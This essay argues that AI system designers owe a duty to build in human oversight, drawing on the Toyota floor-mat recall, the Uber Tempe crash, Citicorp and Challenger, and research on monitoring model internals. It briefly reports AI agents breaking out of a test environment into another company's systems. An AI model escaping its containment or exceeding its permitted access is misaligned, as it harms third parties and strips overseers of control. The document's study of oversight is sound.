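# The duty of senior AI researchers to build in human oversight, and the limits of what individuals can do

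## What human oversight is and who decides whether it is built in

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to understand what the system is doing, correct it and stop it in time. A radiologist exercises oversight when she overrules software that has marked a scan as normal, and so does an engineer who shuts down a program that has started deleting the wrong files. Oversight has become more pressing since companies began to sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's own software. Agents can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad answer mostly does harm once somebody acts on it.

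Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Correcting and stopping a system are both interventions, but a system can allow one without the other. For example, an operator may be able to switch off a faulty model but have no means of repairing it. The current wording of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to monitor, correct and stop high-risk systems.

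### A car with a stuck accelerator

Ordinary machines raise the same problem. In 2007 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, investigated a rubber floor mat in the Lexus ES 350 and Toyota Camry that could come loose and trap the accelerator pedal fully down. NHTSA's closing summary of the case, *ODI Resume* (2007), lists 49 complaints, ten crashes and one death. NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration* reports tests in which the agency's engineers trapped the pedal of a Lexus and tried to stop the car.

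Drivers could feel the car speeding up, but they could not easily tell what would stop it. Many owners complained that neutral was hard to find because its mark on the gear diagram was closest to the gate for sport mode. Toyota's manual covered the engine button in general terms but left out that a driver had to hold it down for three seconds.

Correcting the speed required braking. The brakes used engine vacuum for power assistance, and the engine could not replenish that vacuum with the throttle wide open. Stopping then took more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal instead of the usual 30, and more than 1,000 feet of road instead of the usual distance of less than 200.

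The only remaining option was to switch off the engine. The designers had replaced the key with a button, which took three seconds to work while the car was moving. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats* examined a 2009 crash in California that killed four people, with an experienced highway patrol officer at the wheel, and calculated that the car would have travelled 528 feet in those three seconds.

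The tests showed that the car's electronics could already close the throttle while the accelerator was pressed, and did so briefly when stability control cut in on a sharp bend. Pressing the brake did not close the throttle. The designers had not connected this means of correction to the brake, the control a frightened driver reaches for.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for an overseer to be of any use: the power to affect the outcome, knowledge of what to do and when, self-control, and the intention to prevent the harm. A driver in a runaway Lexus intended to prevent a crash but depended largely on the car's designers for the knowledge and power to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Blaming the driver for not holding a button long enough would be a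 fair example.

### Five decisions that fix oversight in an AI system

Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) argue in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems* that designers of AI systems can leave moral control with humans, weaken it or rule it out. The outcome depends largely on five decisions, most of which developers make before the system has its first customer.

The model's architecture comes first. It is the arrangement of layers and connections that turns an input into an output, and it affects what anyone can later read from the model's inner workings. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained a simple monitor to read the numbers inside language models and pick out errors that the models' own confidence did not reveal. The cleanest comparison used Pythia, a family of small open models that share a training recipe.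 In six Pythia configurations, the monitor's scores correlated with the errors at between 0.21 and 0.38. In three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts that relate one word to another), the correlation was only about 0.10, below Carmichael's threshold for detecting a signal. Size did not explain the drop, since the largest of those three models was about three and a half times as big as the smallest.

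Carmichael concludes that "Architecture selection is a monitoring decision." The measure is narrow, and the comparisons across model families are only observational, so the result does not show that any architecture defeats every kind of monitoring. Architecture also affects whether a model reasons in text that people can read.

The training objective also matters. Carmichael followed two of the Pythia designs through training, and both showed the signal early on. Further training erased it from one of them even as that model got better at predicting text, so a team that tracked only performance would not have noticed. Carmichael proposes training models to preserve such signals and finds no inherent conflict with capability, but someone has to decide to do so.

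Someone also decides what the system logs. Without a record of what an agent did, nobody can work out afterwards what went wrong. Missing information can also make a stop broader than necessary. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A company may have good privacy reasons for not recording such information, but the decision limits what it can do later.

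Human oversight also involves deciding what a system may do without approval. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading how mature an agent is, tests whether actions with real effects either wait for a person's approval or run under limits that keep a mistake from doing serious harm. It separately tests whether mechanisms outside the agent enforce those limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

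Default settings matter a good deal to human oversight. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, requires the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users switch to approving everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in. The programmer Simon Willison doubts that constant requests for approval produce safe behaviour, because people tire of them and click OK. Asking for more approvals can therefore reduce oversight, so designers have to choose which actions deserve a person's attention.

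The remaining decision is who can halt the system, and whether halting it works. *AgentStripes* counts an emergency stop only if it ends work already under way. To see how often AI systems can be stopped in practice, Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of harm. He kept 1,213 of them and found no stop in about 80%. Where someone could in principle have stopped the system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents and physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harm.

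Even a good stop button may not be enough. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator near Boston and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, although beside them was a marked stop button that anyone could press.

### Why these decisions are hard to reverse

Some of these decisions are much harder to reverse than others. A company can change an approval setting quickly, though this annoys customers who have built their work around the old one. It cannot recover records that nobody kept. Architecture is probably the hardest to change, because that means training a new model. A better monitor may not help, since Carmichael found no layer from which the monitor could recover the signal in the models that had lost it.

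Early choices at a few companies also affect products that many other firms sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on three companies' model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Toyota's remedy in 2007 shows the common temptation to fix whatever is easiest to change. The company offered a redesigned floor mat and wrote to about 750,000 owners to explain the danger, but the recall did not extend to the engine button or the brakes.

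### Who decides, and who knows

In an AI company, the chief scientist and the research leads usually choose the architecture and the aims of training. Heads of product set the approval rules and much of the logging. The chief executive and the board control budgets and release dates, and they can decide who may order a shutdown. A senior engineer may shape a design more than a director does, so "system architect" is a useful term for anyone with real say over a system's basic design, whatever their job title. Outsiders often cannot check what these people chose. Staufer and colleagues tried to fill in 240 safety entries for the 30 agents they studied and found no public information for 135 of them.

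The people with authority over a design are often not the people who know its risks. A tester may see that an agent gets around its limits but have no power to delay the launch, and the executive who could delay it may never have read the test results. In July 2026, knowledge and authority were divided between two companies. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez writes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

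### Blame and duty

This split makes blame hard to assign. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) summarises the standard philosophical view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she controlled the actions that caused it and was in a position to know what she was doing. In a large company, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. Ethicists use the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a small part.

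The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which concerns what a person has done and can lead to blame or punishment, from prospective responsibility, which concerns what she ought to see to from now on. Prospective responsibility is easier to assign because it doesn't require proof that one person's choice caused another's injury. It is enough that she has the skill and the position to make harm less likely. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse, since anyone in charge of a design plausibly has a duty to find out what it could do. A designer can therefore owe the public a working way to stop the system before anyone is harmed, and can fail in that duty even if nobody ever is.

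Duties also differ in where they come from. A moral duty binds a person whatever her job or the law. A professional duty comes with a role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term "role-responsibility" for the duties attached to a social role, and professions write some of these into codes. A legal duty is one that a court or regulator can enforce. An act can breach one of these duties without breaching the others. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. A researcher who designs an agent that nobody can reliably halt may well do wrong without breaking any law.

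### What a researcher can do

A researcher who believes that a system will escape proper oversight has four courses of action:

a. Design it differently. This is the most direct remedy, and it needs authority over the design.

b. Speak up, first to managers and then, if they do not act, outside the normal chain of command, which is whistleblowing. Here knowledge of the danger matters more than rank.

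c. Refuse the work or leave. The usual objection is replaceability, the claim that a refusal changes little because someone else will do the work.

d. Press for rules that also bind competitors, who might otherwise gain from the researcher's caution.

A researcher can combine these, but they interfere with each other. Someone who resigns can speak more freely but gives up any say over the design.

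Two claims need testing against real cases. One is that system architects have a duty to build in human oversight because they have a power over it that users and the public lack. The other is that personal restraint cannot replace binding constraint. Personal restraint is one researcher's or company's choice to hold back, which does not oblige others to do the same, while binding constraint is a rule that an outside body can enforce against everyone it covers. *Maintaining Control Over AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, includes similar ideas in a set of pledges for designers to seek to maintain human oversight and for regulators to introduce enforceable standards.

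A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Sceptics about individual duty think employers and markets leave a single researcher with too little power to owe the public much. Critics of regulation think lawmakers understand the technology too poorly, or move too slowly, to do better than conscientious designers.

Lawn mower regulation offers some support for both claims. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Power Lawn Mowers* describes a standard, in force since 1982, that requires the blade of a walk-behind rotary mower to stop within three seconds of the user letting go. *§ 1205.8 Findings* (2013) gives the Commission's reasoning, which dates from 1979. The Commission estimated that blades injured about 77,000 people a year and expected the whole standard, which also covered foot shields, to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of those injuries. It put the cost at about $35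 for the average mower, but at roughly 30% of the price for a petrol push mower with a manual start. A manufacturer that made the change alone would have had to charge far more than its rivals or absorb the cost, and the rule removed that disadvantage. The rule also built on earlier work by engineers. Mowers with a blade brake already existed, and a federal purchasing agency had studied how users liked them before the Commission set any requirement.

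## The Uber test-car crash and the case for holding designers responsible

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the "vehicle operator". Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

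The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but cannot punish anyone. The board's investigators had the car's record of what the software detected and planned, so they could link much of what went wrong to particular design choices.

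### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car was doing 44 mph. Vasquez had just looked down. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | The car came out of a bend onto a straight stretch. |
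| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and held back its braking. |
| About 1 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Vasquez looked up. |
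| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | No further classification | Vasquez turned the wheel, which switched the software off. |
| 0 | | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded its record of her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. As a result, the software kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's path, even as the sensors tracked her walking towards it. More than four seconds passed before it determined that she was in the way.

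The software then took no evasive action for one second. Uber's engineers had added this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the pause began. Afterward, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The software's braking limit was 0.71 g, although the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road.

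The Volvo's factory emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

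That left Vasquez to prevent the crash. She was alone because in the autumn of 2017 Uber had stopped putting a second person in each test car and had given that person's note-taking to the driver, with a tablet to make it simpler. According to the NTSB, Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on a different phone and that she was reading work messages, but in either account she wasn't watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

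### The warning and the prosecution

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice-president of software and several other executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him saying that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also complained of poorly trained drivers and of accidents that nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along a pavement, according to Smart Cities Dive. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he asked Uber to put a second person back in each car. He left the company that month, and The Information, a technology news site, published the email that December.

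Miller's damage figure is hard to reconcile with the company records supplied to the NTSB. They list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may have been counting minor scrapes or cars under manual control. The NTSB agreed with him about the second operator, finding that removing that person had given the remaining operator more to do and taken away a safeguard. Miller knew about the danger but could not order the change, and engineers had faced the question of what to do in that position long before self-driving cars.

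The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, but had no experience in safety management. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, probably while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

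Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), the county attorney there, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only". Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal).

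### From knowledge and control to a duty

The argument for holding designers responsible starts from what they know. Uber trained its operators on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Uber clearly knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, though the people who wrote the training course may never have discussed this with those who wrote the software.

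Designers also control the relevant safety features. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, its software kept its record of an object's movements after reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalkers, and no longer had the one-second pause. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, because engineers had moved Uber's radars to another frequency and decided which system's braking command took priority. Uber simulated the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds earlier and avoided Herzberg. A company that knows exactly which crash it has to avoid will probably do well in such a test, so the result is weak evidence of safety in general, but it does suggest that the engineers were able to fix the flaws.

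Other people could not make these changes. Vasquez could take control by braking or steering, but she could not remove the pause or keep Volvo's braking on while Uber's software drove. Herzberg had even less power. She was not a customer, and nobody had asked whether she accepted the risk.

Finally, the person who is supposed to oversee a system may be unable to do it. People pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails, so they become worse at noticing its failures as it improves. The NTSB reviewed research on this tendency, which is called automation complacency. Vasquez is an awkward example because she had time to act and was breaking a rule, whereas the Lexus driver could not find a way to stop the car. But Uber had reason to expect inattention. In the ten months or so before the crash, it had found 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. A designer who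 relies on people to watch a system has to plan for lapses in their attention.

These facts establish a duty only when combined with a moral premise, usually that anyone who exposes others to a danger and can reasonably reduce it ought to do so. Few people would reject this premise, so the dispute is about what counts as reasonable. The one-second pause was partly defensible because needless hard braking is dangerous too, and other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times. Uber reported success without the pause, but at speeds of no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. The decision to remove the second operator is harder to defend. Uber told the NTSB that this change allowed it to run more test cars, a commercial benefit to weigh against a risk to strangers.

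None of this clears Vasquez, who failed to watch the road. But her failure does not rule out a failure by the people who made her attention the last safeguard, because holding one person responsible does not make others less responsible.

### The nearest human

When an automated system fails and people overlook its designers, the blame can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, she protects the system's reputation while harming her own. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which much of the blame fell on the plant's operators and the plane's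 pilots.

The description fits Vasquez in part. She had real control and neglected it, so blaming her was partly justified. But the description does fit how the consequences were distributed, because she was convicted of a crime while the designers of the pause and the managers who removed her colleague faced no charges. Companies are now taking the operator out of the car. Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving firm Nuro began testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026, according to *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* (Gil, 2026). With nobody at the wheel to blame, the design should be harder to overlook, unless a remote supervisor takes on Vasquez's role.

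In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a test of human control that a company can apply before anything goes wrong. A system must meet two conditions. "Tracking" requires its behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" requires that its actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and who recognises that others may justifiably hold her responsible for it.

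Probably no one at Uber met the tracing condition. Vasquez comes closest, because she had trained for at least three weeks and knew that intervening was her job. But Uber added advanced training on distraction only after the crash, and she had no part in designing the system that relied on her. The engineers understood the braking rules, and the supervisors had recordings they could have used to check whether operators were paying attention. The safety manager, who might have connected these two kinds of information, lacked the background to do so. To meet the condition, Uber would have had to find or appoint someone who understood both the software and its human backup before sending the car out.

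### Many hands, unforeseen uses and the deployer

The most familiar objection is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in a 1980 article on public officials. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Large teams write programs in pieces, often on top of other people's code, and a failure may come from the way the pieces interact. The Tempe crash involved a tracking method that discarded earlier data, a delay before braking, a disabled safety feature and a distracted operator, and Herzberg might have lived if any one of these had been absent.

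Neither Thompson nor Nissenbaum concluded that nobody is responsible. Thompson argued that officials are responsible for what they contributed and could have known, and that other people's involvement does not by itself excuse them. Nissenbaum worried that because responsibility is hard to assign, people would assume nobody has it, and she called for clear standards of care in software. The objection is also much stronger against blame than against a duty to take precautions. Outsiders may never learn who chose a one-second pause, but anyone present when the team chose it could have asked what would happen if the operator was looking away.

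Another objection, that designers cannot foresee how people will use what they build, is weak in the Tempe case, where the use was a planned route and the hazard was a pedestrian. It is stronger for a general AI model, which thousands of businesses may adapt to purposes its developer never considered. But designers can prepare for failure without predicting a particular one. The NTSB accepted that experimental software would make mistakes and concluded that the danger depended on the safeguards around it. Volvo's braking would probably have helped Herzberg even though nobody had predicted the exact sequence of wrong classifications. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to build in more ways to correct and stop a system. If someone else deliberately removes those safeguards, the designer has less responsibility and might owe little more than a warning and a prompt response on learning of the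 misuse.

Some people hold that whoever deploys a system should be responsible for its use, since the deployer chooses the setting, trains the staff and usually takes the profit. Uber was both designer and deployer, so the crash cannot settle whether designers or deployers should be held responsible, but Volvo's role is relevant to the question. Volvo made it possible for Uber to switch off the factory braking, and Uber chose to test on public roads without replacing everything that the braking could do. Uber seems to bear most of the responsibility, because it knew about both the missing safeguard and the test conditions.

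Responsibility should shift toward the developer when the deployer cannot see or alter the relevant part of the design. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can decide who checks its results, but it cannot add a record of the software's reasoning if the developer did not build one in. Each party should be responsible for what it controls, and in most AI products control is divided. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach by placing duties on both providers and deployers.

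### What developers say about themselves

Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University. She agrees with part of the argument about deployers, as she thinks legal liability should rest with the deploying companies or their chief executives. But she holds that developers are moral agents who should have to account for their choices. According to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the developers compartmentalised their work but recognised that they had ethical choices to make. Many felt they lacked the tools or support to make those choices well. One had to trade fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off implied.

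According to Griffin, a developer who objects to a request has poor options. They can quit, do the job badly on purpose, claim that it is technically impossible, or become a whistleblower, which often means giving up their career. Griffin thinks companies benefit from treating developers as replaceable "code monkeys", and that developers go along more easily when they have contributed only a small piece.

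David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found a weaker sense of responsibility in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). They interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power or their job. Many expected someone earlier or later in the chain to deal with them. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since a person can see a moral problem and still believe it is somebody else's. Both rely on small groups of volunteers describing their own conduct, so they cannot show how common either attitude is. They suggest that telling developers about their duties will achieve little if nobody gives them the time and authority to act.

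### The Pope's appeal to developers

Pope Leo XIV discussed designers' responsibility in his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), *Magnifica humanitas*, released on 25 May 2026. "Technology is never neutral," he wrote, because it expresses the interests of those behind it. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports his view that developers must apply moral principles while building a system, because it is too late once the harm is done. He wants responsibility to be clear at every stage, beginning with the people who design and develop AI.

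He also warned that power over technology tends to become opaque and to "evade public oversight" when it is concentrated in a few hands. This complicates the case for designers' responsibility. If moral principles have to be built in from the start, and only a handful of companies build the systems, then a few people end up choosing principles for everyone else. A duty to build in human oversight is easier to reconcile with the Pope's warning than a general duty to make AI good, because oversight lets other people object to the system and change it later.

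Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, spoke at Leo's presentation of the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that developers grow AI models rather than engineer them like a bridge or an aeroplane, and that the models remain partly mysterious to the people who train them. This is better evidence for a duty of caution than for a sceptic's argument that designers know too little to be responsible, because someone who releases a system she does not fully understand has all the more reason to make sure that people can stop it.

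Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing: the need to make money and stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride, and ambition. He thought even sincere people would always feel these pressures, so he asked for informed critics outside the companies who would say when the companies were failing. Such critics can embarrass a company, but they cannot force it to restore a safeguard such as the second person in Uber's test cars.

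## The Citicorp tower, the Challenger launch and the engineer's duty to speak up

Engineering ethics courses often use two American cases to teach what engineers should do when they know of a danger, as Robbie Miller did at Uber. In 1978 the structural engineer William LeMessurier concluded that a New York skyscraper he had designed could blow down, and got it repaired. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other rocket engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

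### The calculation behind the Citicorp repairs

The 59-storey Citicorp tower stands on four huge columns at the middle of its sides instead of at the corners, because the bank had agreed to build over a church on one corner of the site. Behind the aluminium skin, 48 diagonal steel braces help the tower resist the wind. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) gave the first public account of the flaw in these braces, based largely on interviews with LeMessurier, the tower's structural engineer.

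New York's building code required engineers to calculate only the effect of wind blowing straight at a building's face. In June 1978, after a student asked about the columns, LeMessurier worked out the effect of a diagonal wind, which pushes on two faces at once. This wind raised the tension in half of the braces by 40%. The welded joints he had specified could have withstood the increase. A few weeks earlier, however, he had learned that his New York office had let the steel contractor use bolts, which were cheaper.

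The strain on the bolts rose by much more than 40%. Wind pulls a joint apart while the weight of the building presses it together, and the bolts carry only the difference. If the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses with 75, the bolts hold 25. If the pull rises to 140, they have to hold 65, which is the 160% increase LeMessurier found. His team had also classed the braces as trusses rather than columns, which exempted them from a standard safety margin, so there were too few bolts to begin with.

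Wind-tunnel specialists in Canada told him that the real forces could be higher still, because a storm would make the tower vibrate. Using their data and the city's weather records, he estimated that a storm that New York could expect once every sixteen years would break the weakest joint, on the thirtieth floor, and bring down the building. At those odds, the chance of a collapse within ten years is almost one in two. A 410-ton concrete block near the top of the tower, installed to reduce swaying, lowered the risk to one in 55 a year, but it needed electricity, which a storm might cut off.

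LeMessurier considered saying nothing. Instead he told his insurers and the architect, and on 2 August he told the bank. Welders were soon working through the night to attach two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints. When Hurricane Ella approached on 1 September, they had finished the most critical joints. The storm turned out to sea, and the welding ended in October.

### Secrecy, and doubts about the story

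The bank said in a press release that engineers had assured it there was no danger. LeMessurier had supplied the basis for this cover story, a minor finding that winds might be slightly stronger than earlier tests had predicted. The police and the Red Cross had a plan to evacuate the area in a storm, but the people who worked and lived there did not know about it. A newspaper strike then kept most reporters away.

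The main critic of the heroic version is Kremer, who reports in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that the evacuation plan covered 156 city blocks, and that LeMessurier told a trade magazine at the time that the tower had well over the support it needed. LeMessurier later defended such statements as white lies that spared people needless terror. This defense has some merit, since publicity would not have made the welders work faster and forecasters were watching the weather for him. But misleading the public denied thousands of people the chance to decide for themselves whether to stay.

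The silence also kept a safety lesson from other engineers for 17 years. As Engineers Ireland points out, LeMessurier did not try at the time to change New York's building code, although other designers could have made the same mistake. According to Kremer, he told an audience at MIT that he knew of another fifty-storey building likely to collapse, but declined to name it.

His account of the error is also disputed. Two senior colleagues told Kremer that the firm had considered diagonal winds early on and wrongly dismissed them. One of them, Robert McNamara, said he had discussed the change to bolts with LeMessurier, who maintained that he learned of it only after the tower was finished. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* draws on LeMessurier's private file. *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record,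 finds that the book reduces LeMessurier's credit but does not remove it, and puts much of the blame on a fragmented design process. The student's phone call is also uncertain. Diane Hartley, the engineering student who later recognised herself in the story, spoke only to a junior member of the firm, according to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*.

The repairs may have been unnecessary. In NIST's *Blown Away*, Dat Duthinh, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes recalculating the wind loads with modern data. The tower's original test data are confidential, so he used measurements from a model of similar proportions, with 500 pressure sensors read a thousand times a second. He found that winds hitting a face put more demand on the structure than diagonal winds. He concludes that if the designers had made the tower safe against face winds, it was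 also safe against diagonal winds, whether its joints were bolted or welded. That condition is uncertain, because the missing safety margin could have left the joints too weak for any strong wind. LeMessurier had to act on what he and the best specialists available could work out in the summer of 1978.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition the joint flexed open slightly, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second to hold back the hot gas. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to respond. Boisjoly, who worked on the seals at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, compared sealing the gap with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

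Engineers had worried about the joint for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened when its designers expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, asked for a redesign. Instead, NASA and Thiokol accepted more and more damage to the rings as normal. Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, about the seals in July 1985. That month NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, but Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

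On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted a freezing night in Florida. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had less than an hour to prepare their charts for a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, describes the charts, and his testimony adds what he saw when he inspected the used boosters:

| Motor | O-ring temperature | Gas leaking past the first ring |
|---|---|---|
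| Four ground-test motors | 47 to 52°F | None, but technicians had repaired holes in the protective putty |
| Shuttle flight, January 1985 | 53°F | Jet-black grease around 80 degrees of one joint and 110 degrees of another |
| Shuttle flight, October 1985 | 75°F | A smaller amount of grease, not quite as black |
| Challenger, forecast for 9 a.m. | 29°F | Unknown |

This evidence could be read as inconclusive, because seals had leaked on a warm day and the coldest test motors had not leaked at all. NASA's managers pressed Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data since October.

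Better evidence existed, but none of the charts he describes compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed the Commission's later comparison, which used air temperatures. Only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had heat damage to the O-rings, while every colder launch did. The air was at 36°F when Challenger took off, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

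Lund recommended delaying the launch until the O-rings reached at least 53°F, the lowest temperature in earlier flights. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's managers then asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

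Witnesses told the Rogers Commission that Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, said during that half-hour that they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke up. The next morning, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, after hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster.

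Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail. No engineer could have proved that, and anyone who requires such proof before stopping a system will usually let it continue. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the six joints held, so even a correct warning would have looked wrong for most of them.

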